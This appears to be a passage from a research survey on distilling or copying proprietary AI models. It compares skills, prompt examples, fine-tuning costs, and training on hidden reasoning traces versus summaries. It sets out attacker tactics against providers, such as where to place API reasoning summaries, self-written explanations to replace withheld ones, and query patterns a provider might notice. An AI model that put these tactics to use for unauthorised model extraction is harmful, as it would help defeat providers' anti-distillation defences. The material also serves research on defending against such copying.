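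*SkillMentor* (2026) reports the opposite of the first row. The weaker model always did better with a stronger model's skills than with none, but consistently worse than with skills it had developed itself. The paper suggests that strong models make fewer mistakes in practice, so their advice leaves out steps that weaker models still need. In contrast, *Program-Aided Patchable Skill Evolution* (2026) tested three models as both authors and users, and the strongest author's skills gave the best average for all three. Even *WikiSkill* contains exceptions. Skills written by the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3.5-4B slightly lowered its own score on questions about office documents, from 30.2% to 28.5%, but raised Qwen-3.6-27B's score from 42.1% to 52.9%.

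### Advice fitted to the small model's mistakes

One way to deal with missing steps is to have the strong target model identify where the small model goes wrong. *Skill Transfer* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a public skill that already helps the strong model, such as Anthropic's instructions for handling spreadsheets. Both models attempt the same set of about 20 training tasks. The strong model then turns each session into a list of steps, labelled by role (setup, execution, validation and so on), and compares the two lists.

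The gap between the lists is the lowest total penalty for matching their steps in order. A step with no partner adds 1, a pair with the same role but a different technique adds 0.5, and a perfect match adds nothing. Dividing the total by the number of steps in both lists gives a score between 0 and 1. For example, two lists of five steps with a total penalty of 4 have a score of 4/10 = 0.4. The strong model looks for gaps that recur across tasks, edits the skill to close them, and repeats this up to six times. The researchers keep whichever version does best on 30 further tasks.

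A typical gap is that the strong model reopens the spreadsheet after editing it and checks the cells, while the weak one only checks that it recalculated without errors. The original skill leaves out the cell check because the strong model does it anyway.

| Small model | Test | No skill | Public skill | Edited skill | Target with public skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Spreadsheets | 15.5% | 25.5% | 48.5% | 67.5% |
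| GPT-5.4-mini | Spreadsheets | 48.0% | 39.5% | 51.5% | 67.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Treasury documents | 17.1% | 8.6% | 18.6% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Treasury documents | 21.4% | 14.3% | 30.0% | 57.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Data analysis | 74.7% | 68.7% | 80.7% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Data analysis | 77.3% | 81.3% | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Spreadsheets | 22.0% | 15.5% | 26.0% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Data analysis | 19.3% | 7.3% | 22.0% | 74.0% |

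The target was GPT-5.4 for the GPT models and Qwen3.5-122B for the Qwen models. In six of the eight cases, models did worse with the public skill than with no skill. The edited skill always did better than both, but its gain over no skill was at most 9 points, except for GPT-4.1-mini's 33-point gain on spreadsheets.

The edits also raised GPT-5.4's own spreadsheet score from 67.5% to between 76.5% and 81.3%. As with Claude on ALFWorld, the text did more than pass on what the target could already do reliably. *Branch2Skill* (2026) reports a similar result. GPT-5.5 wrote a spreadsheet skill based on GPT-5.4's work, and the skill raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 36.1% to 46.8% and GPT-5.5's own score from 41.8% to 73.6%, a gain about three times as large.

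Fitting advice to the small model has another drawback for an attacker, who has to send the small model's sessions to the target for written feedback in every round. This takes more queries than collecting answers once, and a provider could notice that a customer keeps submitting another model's failures for correction.

### Can a prompt supply missing ability?

Text in a prompt conveys format well. In *From LoRA to Language* (2026), a short written skill raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household chores, from 5.2% to 54.5%, and Qwen3.5-4B's from 2.2% to 66.4%. Without a skill, both models failed mostly by issuing invalid commands, and any skill corrected this, so part of the gain has little to do with knowing how to do the chores.

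Examples can also supply local conventions. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes In-Context Examples Effective for Code Generation?*, gave models five pieces of existing code with each programming task, with no stronger model involved. Here are the results for Qwen2.5-32B:

| Task | No examples | Random examples | Best retrieved examples | The correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions in real projects | 15.2% | 16.8% | 36.8% | 78.8% |
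| LeetCode problems in Python | 55.3% | 53.6% | 56.6% | 98.6% |

For the projects, relevant examples more than doubled the success rate. For instance, one function had to return text beginning with `urn:xmpp:caps#`, which a programmer could not guess but could find in a retrieved test. On LeetCode problems, which are self-contained puzzles, solutions to similar problems gave no significant improvement, even when they used the same algorithm. The model could use the correct solution when it was in the prompt. It may have been unable to apply a related solution to a new problem, or it may have already known the common algorithms and learned nothing new from the examples.

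Results from Cai and colleagues suggest that advice does little for a model that finds the task too hard. With its long-reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B improved from 29.1% to 33.5% on AIME24 when given its own advice. Reinforcement learning costing about $10,000 raised Qwen2.5-32B from 29.6% to 67.0%. However, the weaker models wrote their own advice, and advice from a stronger model might have helped them more. In web searching, QwQ-32B scored 27.5% without advice and 25.5% with it, but this is weak evidence of harm because the difference is one question out of 51.

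A model may also lack basic knowledge of the subject. *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* (2026) examines code completion in Pharo, a little-used programming language. Fine-tuned models did much better than the original ones, whatever information from the project the researchers put in the prompt. This information was mostly lists of available methods rather than solved examples, but it would also be hard to convey a whole language in a few examples.

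Other evidence suggests that the examples are more to blame than the small model's ability. Sarukkai and colleagues looked at 53 AppWorld tasks that the target completed and GPT-4.1-mini failed despite its examples. A Gemini model judged that the examples were at fault in 48 of them, including 33 in which they did not show the necessary operation. One task was to remove songs from a queue, and the retrieved sessions showed how to list the queue but not how to delete from it properly. Only about one failure came from ignoring something the examples did show. If that is right, better coverage would fix most failures, and the small model's ability hardly limits it. But the researchers asked the judge what the examples "fail to teach", which encourages it to blame the examples, and a more capable model would have worked out how to delete the songs without being shown, as the target did.

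*SKILL-DISCO* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, completed 98.5% of ALFWorld tasks when given a library of skills drawn from GPT-4o's sessions, compared with 96.3% for GPT-4o itself. ALFWorld is a favourable case, since every command is simple and the difficulty lies in choosing the right sequence. But prompts can help with more than format. *CL4SE* (2026), a study of software engineering tasks, found that context improved code review, which takes judgement, far more than it improved tasks that depend on matching patterns.

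Most of these results fit the idea that a prompt helps when the small model can carry out each step but needs to be told which steps to take or what form the answer should have. The edited skills helped least for Qwen3.5-2B on data analysis and GPT-4.1-mini on Treasury documents, where the target performed far better and many of the failures may have been errors in carrying out a step. Lan and colleagues also consider such failures difficult to fix with a better skill.

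No study seems to have tested this kind of copying directly on code summarisation or on writing short functions. The studies that use a stronger model's text cover agents, spreadsheets and maths, while those on code translation and generation use existing code as examples. AppWorld is the closest match because its agent writes code, but much of the difficulty there is knowing how the apps work. A few of the target's summaries would probably teach a capable small model the expected length and style, but it is unclear whether they would also make its descriptions more accurate.

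### Fifty examples in every call, or one round of training

Examples in the prompt are cheap to start with and expensive to keep using. Suppose each prompt carries n examples of t tokens at a price of p per token, and a trained copy costs F to make, including its data. If the two cost the same to run in every other respect, training becomes cheaper after

N = F / (n · t · p)

calls. (This ignores the cost of buying the examples, which is small for 50 short answers.)

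In the translation experiments by Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues, a prompt with 25 examples averaged about 22,100 tokens, or roughly 880 per example. At that rate, 50 examples take about 44,000 tokens, which add 1.76 cents to each call at GPT-4.1-mini's October 2025 price of $0.40 per million input tokens. *Reasoning Distillation and Structural Alignment for Improved Code Generation* (2025) puts the total cost of generating the data and fine-tuning a small code model at about $50. The examples would cost as much as fine-tuning after 50 / 0.0176, or about 2,800 calls, which a developer tool could easily make in a day.

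Caching changes the result considerably. Providers charge less for text at the start of a prompt if they have recently processed the same text. Zhang and colleagues found that this cut their bill for input by 82.6%. With the same saving here, and with the $10,000 for reinforcement learning as a second value of F, the break-even points are:

| Cost of the trained copy | 50 examples | 50 examples, cached | 5 examples | 5 examples, cached |
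|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 2,800 calls | 16,000 | 28,000 | 160,000 |
| $10,000 | 570,000 calls | 3.3 million | 5.7 million | 33 million |

The discount applies to fixed examples and written procedures, which are the same in every call. Retrieved examples change with each call, so the attacker pays full price for most of them but needs far fewer. Since translation did best with 5 to 25 examples, few attackers would have reason to send 50.

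The calculation also leaves out any extra cost of hosting a trained copy. Cai and colleagues put the rent for a graphics processor at $0.50 an hour, or $12 a day. That would pay for including 50 uncached examples in each of about 680 calls a day, so an attacker making only a few hundred calls a day would never recover the cost of training.

Training can still produce a better copy than prompting. On ALFWorld, Sarukkai and colleagues got 94% by fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini on the target's sessions, compared with 87% by putting examples in the prompt. But on AppWorld, their fine-tuned Llama model failed every task even though its training loss levelled off normally, and they abandoned it. Such problems are at least quick to find and fix when using prompts.

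An attacker can also combine trained weights with written advice, within limits. *From LoRA to Language* took a model with a LoRA, a small set of extra weights trained for ALFWorld, and added written advice to its prompt. A 148-word skill raised its score from 81.3% to 85.8%, but the full 847-word version lowered it to 71.6%. The LoRA had been trained without such text in the prompt, and the long version made the input too different from its training data.

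## What the target's reasoning adds to a copy

Most of the copies described so far learned from finished answers or an agent's visible actions, without the reasoning trace, which providers usually hide. Hiding the trace protects a model only to the extent that a copy could learn more from it than from the text customers see.

The 2023 study of code skills can't show how much the target's reasoning adds to a copy, because few of text-davinci-003's step-by-step answers contained any real reasoning. Better evidence from 2026 is mixed.

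### One bug, four kinds of training data

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair this function:

```python
def add_tag(tag, tags=[]):
    tags.append(tag)
    return tags
```

Calling `add_tag("a")` returns `["a"]`, as it should. But calling `add_tag("b")` next returns `["a", "b"]` instead of `["b"]`. Here are four invented records of how the target might fix it:

```
Final answer
  Change tags=[] to tags=None, and start the function with
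  "if tags is None: tags = []".

Visible actions
  Run add_tag("a"), then add_tag("b").
  Print add_tag.__defaults__, which gives (['a', 'b'],).
  Edit the function and run both calls again.

Reasoning summary
  Both calls use the same default list, so I'll create a new one
  inside the function.

Reasoning trace
  "a" survives from the first call, but there is no global variable.
  Python creates a default value once, when it defines the function,
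  so both calls append to the same list. I could copy the list, but a
  caller who passes a list may expect it to change. Better to use None
  and create the list inside. The check has to be "is None", because
  "not tags" would also replace an empty list that a caller passed in.
```

A copy trained on the final answer might learn to replace `[]` with `None`. That works here but doesn't help with `def log(text, time=datetime.now())`, which gives every message the same time. The two bugs look different but have the same cause, and only the summary and the trace include a cause. The trace also includes two fixes that the target rejected, which don't appear in the answer.

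Intermediate steps also make it clearer what the copy needs to improve. Say the copy gives the right diagnosis a probability of 0.2. After the right diagnosis, it writes the right fix with probability 0.9, and after a wrong one with probability 0.02. Its overall chance of writing the right fix is

0.2 · 0.9 + 0.8 · 0.02 = 0.196.

Training on the answer alone gives a loss of −ln 0.196 = 1.63, whether the copy is weak at diagnosis or at coding. Training on the trace gives separate losses of −ln 0.2 = 1.61 for the diagnosis and −ln 0.9 = 0.11 for the fix, so most of the correction goes to the diagnosis.

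An agent's visible actions reveal some of its reasoning. For example, someone who sees the target print `__defaults__` can guess what it suspected. The more of its thinking an agent acts on, the less an attacker loses when the provider hides the reasoning trace.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's comparisons

In October 2026 Anthropic published a comparison between training on full traces and training on summaries. 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* reports that a model trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 bug repairs, while training on summarised traces gave 71.8%. The 8.6-point gap equals 43 bugs, too many to explain by chance in which bugs the test includes.

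Faros AI's *What engineering leaders need to know about Claude Opus 4.8* gives the target's score as 88.6%, citing Anthropic's documentation. If Anthropic tested all three models in the same way, training on full traces instead of summaries roughly halved the copy's distance from the target, from 16.8 points to 8.2. But the copy trained on summaries still reached 81% of the target's score.

许's account gives neither the base model's name nor its own score, so we can't tell how large either gain was. If the model could already repair 70% of the bugs, summaries added only 1.8 points and traces added 10.4. If it started at 40%, summaries added 31.8 points and traces 40.4, so summaries provided almost four-fifths of the gain that traces did. Hiding the trace would be a strong defence against copying this skill in the first case and a fairly weak one in the second.

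OpenAI reported a similar experiment in November 2026. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) describes two copies made from the same base model, one trained on exact traces and the other on summaries and final answers. The training data included traces from a target at the level of GPT-6 Astra. The copy trained on exact traces generally scored higher on cybersecurity benchmarks. O’Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) adds that the training data covered coding and defensive security, and that the advantage of traces remained after fine-tuning and a small amount of reinforcement learning. O’Shei gives no scores, so the experiment supports Anthropic's result on the direction of the effect but not on its size.

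A better start can make the later reinforcement learning more productive. A model that can already solve more of the practice problems has more successes to learn from, as CNAS (2026), an American think tank, explains. With GRPO and a pass-or-fail reward, the copy learns nothing from a group of eight attempts if they all fail. A copy that solves a problem 2% of the time gets at least one success in 1 − 0.98⁸, or 15%, of its groups. At 10%, that rises to 57%. A modest advantage from traces could therefore grow during reinforcement learning, although neither account of OpenAI's experiment shows that it did.

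Both companies sell models whose reasoning traces they hide, and they published these results while explaining their defences against copying. They therefore had little incentive to look for the best way to train on summaries, though this is no reason to doubt the scores.

### Learning to act from an empty reasoning block

*CoT-Proxy* (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, 2026) looked for a benefit from the target's reasoning. Its copies started as Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B, open models that already write their own reasoning traces. Qwen3-4B scored 74.7% on the AIME25 maths competition but completed only 7.3% of the tasks in AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated apps. It could evidently reason, so it may only have needed to learn what to do.

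The researchers prepared three versions of the training data:

| Version | Inside the reasoning block | After the block |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | The target's reasoning | The action |
| Actions only | Nothing | The action |
| CoT-proxy | Nothing | A short summary of the reasoning, then the action |

In the last two versions, the data-preparation program adds an empty reasoning block that the loss ignores, so the copy learns which action follows an empty block but doesn't learn to leave the block empty. In use, the copy gets only the marker that opens the block, so it writes its own reasoning before acting. The training still carries over, which the researchers call cross-format transfer.

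To protect the small model's existing skills, they added a penalty against drift. Before training, the small model answered prompts about maths, chat and following instructions. Each training step then combined 17 sessions from the target with 3 of these old answers. With q for the copy and q₀ for the small model before training, the loss is

−(1/Nₜ) Σᵢ ln qᵢ(yᵢ) + (1/Nᵣ) Σⱼ Σᵥ q₀ⱼ(v) · ln( q₀ⱼ(v) / qⱼ(v) ).

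The first part covers the Nₜ tokens of the target's text that the copy has to learn. The second part covers the Nᵣ tokens of the old answers and has the form of classic distillation, with an earlier version of the small model as the teacher. The attacker can compute this second part because it uses only the small model's probabilities.

Training on full traces cut Qwen3-4B's AIME25 score from 74.7% to 68.9% without the penalty, and to 74.2% with it. The penalty made less difference to the actions-only copy, which scored 71.1% without it and 71.7% with it. The penalty also depends on using old answers from outside the task. When the old answers came from AppWorld instead, the actions-only copy finished at its starting score of 7.3%, because the penalty preserved the behaviour that training was supposed to change.

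They first used an open target, Qwen3.6-27B, whose full traces were available. The target scored 60.7% on AppWorld and 69.3% on SWE-bench Verified.

| Copy and test | Before training | Actions only | CoT-proxy | Full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AppWorld | 7.3% | 17.9% | 34.5% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, AppWorld | 11.5% | 25.4% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, SWE-bench | 2.7% | 5.5% | 15.1% | 3.9% |
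| Qwen3-32B, SWE-bench | 5.8% | 14.3% | 21.7% | 21.1% |

Actions alone improved both copies on both tests, and summaries improved them further. Copies given summaries scored higher than those given full traces in every row, but the difference was statistically significant only for Qwen3-4B on SWE-bench. The other three rows suggest only that copies did not do measurably worse with summaries than with traces.

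The target's reasoning was already short, though, averaging only 124 tokens per turn on AppWorld and 81 on SWE-bench. The summaries averaged 26 and 20 tokens, and may have kept everything important. The copies trained on full traces also ran out of their token allowance in 20% of AppWorld sessions for Qwen3-4B and 35% for Qwen3-32B, so the limit may have caused some of their failures.

### A target that hides its reasoning

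Kopiczko and colleagues then copied GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model whose reasoning traces are hidden. They used only its visible outputs and the summaries from its API. Luna scored 89.3% on AppWorld and 88.2% on SWE-bench.

| Copy and test | Before training | Actions only | With API summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AppWorld | 7.3% | 35.1% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, AppWorld | 11.5% | 44.4% | 59.1% |
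| Qwen3-4B, SWE-bench | 2.7% | 18.0% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, SWE-bench | 5.8% | 27.8% | 35.2% |

The AppWorld copies needed data from only three sessions on each of 90 tasks. For SWE-bench, the researchers ran Luna 4,000 times, kept the 2,970 sessions that fixed the bug, and trained each copy once.

On AppWorld, where the amount of data was similar for both targets, Luna's actions alone produced better copies than Qwen3.6-27B's full traces. Qwen3-4B scored 35.1% with Luna's actions and 29.2% with Qwen3.6-27B's traces, while Qwen3-32B scored 44.4% and 27.8%. An attacker may therefore do better with a strong target that hides its reasoning than with a weaker one that shows it. The SWE-bench scores are less useful for this comparison because the Luna copies had about twelve times as many sessions to learn from.

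The copies remained far behind Luna, especially at repairing bugs. Hidden reasoning may be part of the cause, but copies with full access to Qwen3.6-27B's reasoning also fell well short of their target. On SWE-bench, Qwen3-32B reached 30% of Qwen3.6-27B's score with full traces and 40% of Luna's with summaries.

### Where to put the summary

An attacker can easily waste a summary by putting it in the obvious place, inside the reasoning block, as a short substitute for the missing trace. When Kopiczko and colleagues did this with Luna's summaries, Qwen3-4B scored 33.9% on AppWorld, slightly below the 35.1% it reached with no summaries. It scored 48.2% when they placed the same text after the empty block.

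The copy's own reasoning suggests why. Before training, the median reasoning block in Qwen3-4B's AppWorld sessions had 541 tokens, and 98% of its blocks in the first two turns contained the word "Wait". After training on Qwen3.6-27B's full traces, the median fell to 70 tokens and only 5% of those early blocks contained "Wait". The copy had adopted the target's terse reasoning style. Training on a one-sentence summary inside the block probably makes the copy's reasoning even terser. The CoT-proxy copy's median also fell, to 49 tokens, but it still wrote some long passages, mostly kept its own wording, and never wrote a summary in use.

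Attackers also have to remove the target's other visible remarks, such as a sentence announcing the next step. When the researchers left these in, the actions-only version of Qwen3-4B scored 4.6% with the open target and 5.6% with Luna, both lower than its score without training. Perhaps the copy learned to work out its actions in visible remarks, outside the reasoning block, and made less use of its reasoning.

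If a provider stops returning summaries of the target's reasoning, attackers can write their own explanations. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B the task, the latest observation and the target's action, but not its reasoning, and asked it to explain the action. Training on these explanations gave 29.0% on AppWorld, compared with 17.9% for actions alone and 34.5% for summaries of the real reasoning. The explanations therefore provided about two-thirds of the gain from real summaries. However, this experiment used the open target, and the same model chose the actions and explained them. An attacker's model might be worse at explaining the choices of a much stronger one.

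### Shortened traces

*Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) tested shorter reasoning on questions about maths, science, medicine and common sense, most of them multiple choice, but not on coding. Two open targets, Qwen3.5-397B and gpt-oss-120B, each produced about 283,000 traces that led to correct answers. Two other models then shortened every trace to its essential steps, leaving an average of 9% to 21% of the original length.

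The table shows overall accuracy for copies of Qwen3.5-397B trained with LoRA. The middle column gives the better of the two shortened versions.

| Copy | Answers only | Shortened traces | Full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 39.0% | 50.6% | 52.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.0% | 62.1% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 78.1% | 83.0% | 86.2% |

Full traces gave the best accuracy for every copy, with both targets and both training methods. Answers alone gave the worst, with the copies in the table scoring 7 to 14 points lower than with full traces. When the researchers updated all the weights instead of using LoRA, training on answers alone sometimes failed completely. Qwen3.5-0.8B fell to 0.1% accuracy and kept writing until it reached the length limit on almost every question. This looks more like a training fault than a measure of how much a copy can learn from answers.

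The content of the shortened traces mattered as well as their length. Griot and colleagues also trained copies on original traces cut off at the length of the more heavily shortened version. For the two smaller models in the table, these copies usually did worse than those trained on rewritten traces. In the bug example, cutting the trace off after its first sentence would leave out the cause, which the summary states.

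Shortening also saved money by cutting the training text to 12–30% of its full length and making training 2 to 7.6 times faster. The finished copies produced 3 to 19 times less text before answering. For an attacker who wants a cheap substitute, these savings may be worth losing three points of accuracy, even when full traces are available.

Unlike Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B, the three copies in the table began as base models that had not yet been trained to work through problems, so the target's text had to teach them how to reason as well as what to answer. A copy trained on answers alone learned to answer immediately, so it also lost the benefit of thinking during the test. Kopiczko and colleagues' actions-only copies, by contrast, still reasoned before each action.

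### How much hiding the reasoning costs

The next table shows each copy's score with summaries or shortened traces minus its score with full traces, so a negative number means the attacker's copy did worse without the full traces. For Griot and colleagues, the table covers both targets and both training methods, again using the better shortened version.

| Source | Task | Copy | Difference in points |
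|---|---|---|---|
| 许, on Anthropic's experiment | SWE-bench Verified | not named | −8.6 |
| Kopiczko and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3-4B | +11.2 |
| Kopiczko and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3-32B | +0.6 |
| Kopiczko and colleagues | AppWorld | Qwen3-4B | +5.3 |
| Kopiczko and colleagues | AppWorld | Qwen3-32B | +2.0 |
| Griot and colleagues | General questions | 0.8 billion parameters | −2.2 to −5.9 |
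| Griot and colleagues | General questions | 8 to 9 billion | −3.2 to −8.3 |
| Griot and colleagues | General questions | 20 billion | −4.6 to −6.8 |

The SWE-bench rows conflict even on which kind of data is better, but the experiments have little in common beyond the test. Qwen3-4B barely learned to repair bugs from full traces, reaching 3.9%, while Anthropic's copy reached 80.4%. Anthropic must have started with a far more capable model, used far more data, or both. A strong copy can probably follow long, difficult reasoning that a small one can only imitate superficially. This would also explain why Cui and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter copies got worse when their target answered step by step.

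"Summary" also means very different things across studies. Kopiczko and colleagues summarised a short passage of reasoning in at most two sentences, while Griot and colleagues kept the essential steps of traces that could be many thousands of characters long. An API summary may leave out more than either. If Anthropic put its summaries inside the reasoning block, a better recipe might have closed part of the 8.6-point gap.

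Size alone does not predict how much worse a copy performs without the target's reasoning summaries. With actions but no summaries, Qwen3-4B scored 11 points lower on AppWorld than with full traces, and Qwen3-32B scored only 2 points lower. On SWE-bench, the larger model scored 7 points lower without the summaries, while the smaller one scored slightly higher. The small model's existing abilities and how much of the target's thinking shows in its actions seem to matter more than size.

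If an attacker can get summaries, a reasonable estimate is that hiding the trace lowers the copy's score only slightly on app-like agent tasks and by up to about 9 points on harder ones. The loss is larger if the attacker gets only answers, at least for a model that has not learned to reason. The estimate is least certain for leading models, since nobody outside the provider can properly use Kopiczko and colleagues' method to compare Luna's traces with its summaries. It also assumes that the trace stays hidden, but Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that attackers have sometimes managed to extract Claude's reasoning.

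## Telling a copied skill from a copied style

A benchmark score shows that a copy has a skill only if the benchmark tests that skill. Fine-tuning can teach a small model to write like the target without teaching it to do what the target does. Here are two invented answers to a request for a function that finds the median:

```python
# Target
def median(xs):
    """Return the median of a non-empty list."""
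    ys = sorted(xs)
    mid = len(ys) // 2
    return ys[mid] if len(ys) % 2 else (ys[mid - 1] + ys[mid]) / 2

# Copy
def median(xs):
    """Return the median of a non-empty list."""
    mid = len(xs) // 2
    return xs[mid] if len(xs) % 2 else (xs[mid - 1] + xs[mid]) / 2
```

The copy has the target's layout and description but never sorts the list. It gives the right answer for `[1, 2, 3]`, but for `[3, 1, 2]` it returns 1 instead of 2. Someone who glanced at both functions might well rate them equally.

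### The False Promise study

In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned LLaMA, Meta's language model, on ChatGPT's answers and reported near parity with ChatGPT. The developers of one copy, Vicuna, put its quality at 90% of ChatGPT's. Many people in the industry concluded that companies with proprietary models would soon have no advantage. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by building their own copies.

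The researchers started from GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion. To imitate ChatGPT broadly, they paid no API fees and instead gathered conversations people had already posted online, including about 50,000 dialogues from the website ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges with Discord bots. They trained copies on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens.

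About 70 crowd workers then compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70% of the copies' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The trends were the same when GPT-4 judged the answers, though it favoured ChatGPT slightly more. The researchers had removed coding prompts because crowd workers could not reliably judge the answers to them.

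The benchmark results were much worse. On MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), Natural Questions (facts from Wikipedia) and HumanEval (programming problems), the broad copies scored no higher than the models they started from, and sometimes lower. More data did not help, but a larger starting model did.

The copies had learned ChatGPT's style. The last column of this table compares a second ChatGPT answer with the first, which gives a rough upper limit:

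| Measure | LLaMA | Copy, 20M tokens | Copy, 150M tokens | ChatGPT again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Ends with a summary when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Overlap in words | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Authoritative tone | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

Much of the change came with the first 20 million tokens. When asked how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another, ChatGPT and the best copy both wrote an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but the copy's was completely wrong.

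Gudibande and colleagues also tried to copy a single skill, answering short factual questions. They gave ChatGPT examples drawn from ten real questions and answers, and had it write 6,000 similar ones. These are the scores on Natural Questions:

| Model | Before training | Broad imitation | Imitation of one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | | |

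Imitating ChatGPT on the one task closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between LLaMA 13B and ChatGPT, while imitating it broadly widened the gap by 5 points. The researchers concluded that copying a specific behaviour is far more feasible than copying everything ChatGPT can do.

Some of this contrast may be due to format. Natural Questions is scored by exact match, so a paragraph containing the right name can still score zero. The broad copies had learned to write paragraphs, while the narrow ones had learned to answer in a few words. Also, 6,000 generated questions can't have contained most of the facts in the test. Gudibande and colleagues think that the conversational training data conflicted with the benchmarks, and that fine-tuning mostly helps a model draw on knowledge it already has.

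### Which conclusions survived

The paper's conclusion that imitation does little for coding and problem solving has not held up. In the same year, training on GPT-3.5's answers produced WizardCoder, which wrote far better code than the model it started from. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training on a stronger model's reasoning as highly effective and notes that a small, high-quality dataset is often enough. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested six copies of DeepSeek-R1 on reasoning problems. The copies averaged 90.0%, compared with 85.7% for sibling models that had not trained on R1's reasoning and 97.2% for R1 itself.

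These later results came from better data and stronger starting models. WizardCoder trained on coding tasks, and the R1 copies trained on worked reasoning instead of casual chat. The later results contradict the paper's pessimistic conclusion more than its explanation, which was that imitation helps on tasks the training data covers well and that the starting model matters a great deal.

Recent work also supports the warning that imitation can make a model worse. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) reports that, in most of the set-ups it examined, the student scored lower after training on a teacher's reasoning than it had before. Earlier studies missed this because they compared trained copies only with one another. Anyone judging a copy therefore needs the same model's score from before training.

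Gudibande and colleagues expected the target model's ability to be a rough upper limit on the copy's. That is a reasonable rule for broad ability but not for a single test. CodeLlama, for example, easily outscored Mixtral on HumanEval+ after learning from Mixtral's answers.

A copy that gains skill may still pick up some of the target's habits only superficially. Hu and colleagues checked whether models write more reasoning for problems that take people longer to solve. The correlation was 0.64 for R1, 0.34 for its copies and 0.53 for the siblings. The copies wrote about as much as R1 overall but did not divide their reasoning among problems the way R1 did, and they used about 2.4 times as many tokens per correct answer as the siblings. Human reaction times are an indirect standard, but the copies also matched R1's own pattern of reasoning lengths no better than the siblings did.

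### Text similarity and working code

The faulty median function would score well on any measure of text similarity, since most of its text matches the target's. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced HumanEval, compared the BLEU scores of programs that passed its tests with those of programs that failed. The two ranges overlapped heavily, and wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. CodeBLEU also compares the code's structure, but it doesn't run the code.

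Chen and colleagues ran the programs instead. For each problem, the model writes n programs, of which c pass all the tests. The score is

pass@k = the average over problems of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k programs in which none works, so pass@k estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

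Suppose a target and its copy each write ten programs for two problems:

| Model | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 8 work | 2 work | 50% | 89% |
| Copy | 10 work | 0 work | 50% | 50% |

On problem 1, only two of the target's programs fail, so any five must include at least one that works. On problem 2, the target scores 1 − C(8, 5)/C(10, 5) = 1 − 56/252 = 0.78, so its average across the two problems is 0.89. The shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵, which Chen and colleagues show is biased, gives only 0.67 for problem 2. A customer who always takes the first program would find the two models equally good, but only the target can solve problem 2.

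Comparing pass@1 with higher values of k helps to show what copying adds. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose accuracy on Math500 rose from 60% to 68% after training on a teacher's reasoning. This training was meant to add no new knowledge, and the range of problems the model could solve given many attempts did not grow. A copy trained by DeepSeek improved in both accuracy and range. The paper concludes that copying extends what a model can solve only when the training data brings new knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues' view of fine-tuning therefore still explains some gains, but not all.

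### Agreement with the target

Measuring fidelity requires comparing the copy's answers with the target's, which neither text similarity to a reference solution nor a test suite does. In *Model Leeching*, Birch, Hackett and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment that made this comparison for question answering. Their method is one of the six that Liu and colleagues compared. The experiment used SQuAD, a dataset of 100,000 questions about short passages. The researchers told ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo to answer with exact words from the passage, or "UNSURE". About a sixth of the requests failed or gave unusable replies. The remaining 83,335 answers took 48 hours to collect and cost $50.

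The researchers trained six small public models on most of the answers and set aside 7,205 for testing. The best copy gave exactly the same answer as ChatGPT 73% of the time. Its accuracy was 75%, compared with ChatGPT's 74%, even though it answered 27% of the questions differently. Some of those differences are trivial, such as "in 1988" instead of "1988", but others probably come from questions that only one of the models got right.

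The 73% also overstates how much the copy learned from ChatGPT. Birch and colleagues trained the same small models on SQuAD's human-written answers, and switching to ChatGPT's answers raised agreement with ChatGPT by at most 10.49%. A model trained only on the human answers would therefore have agreed with ChatGPT on more than 60% of the questions, mainly because both are usually right.

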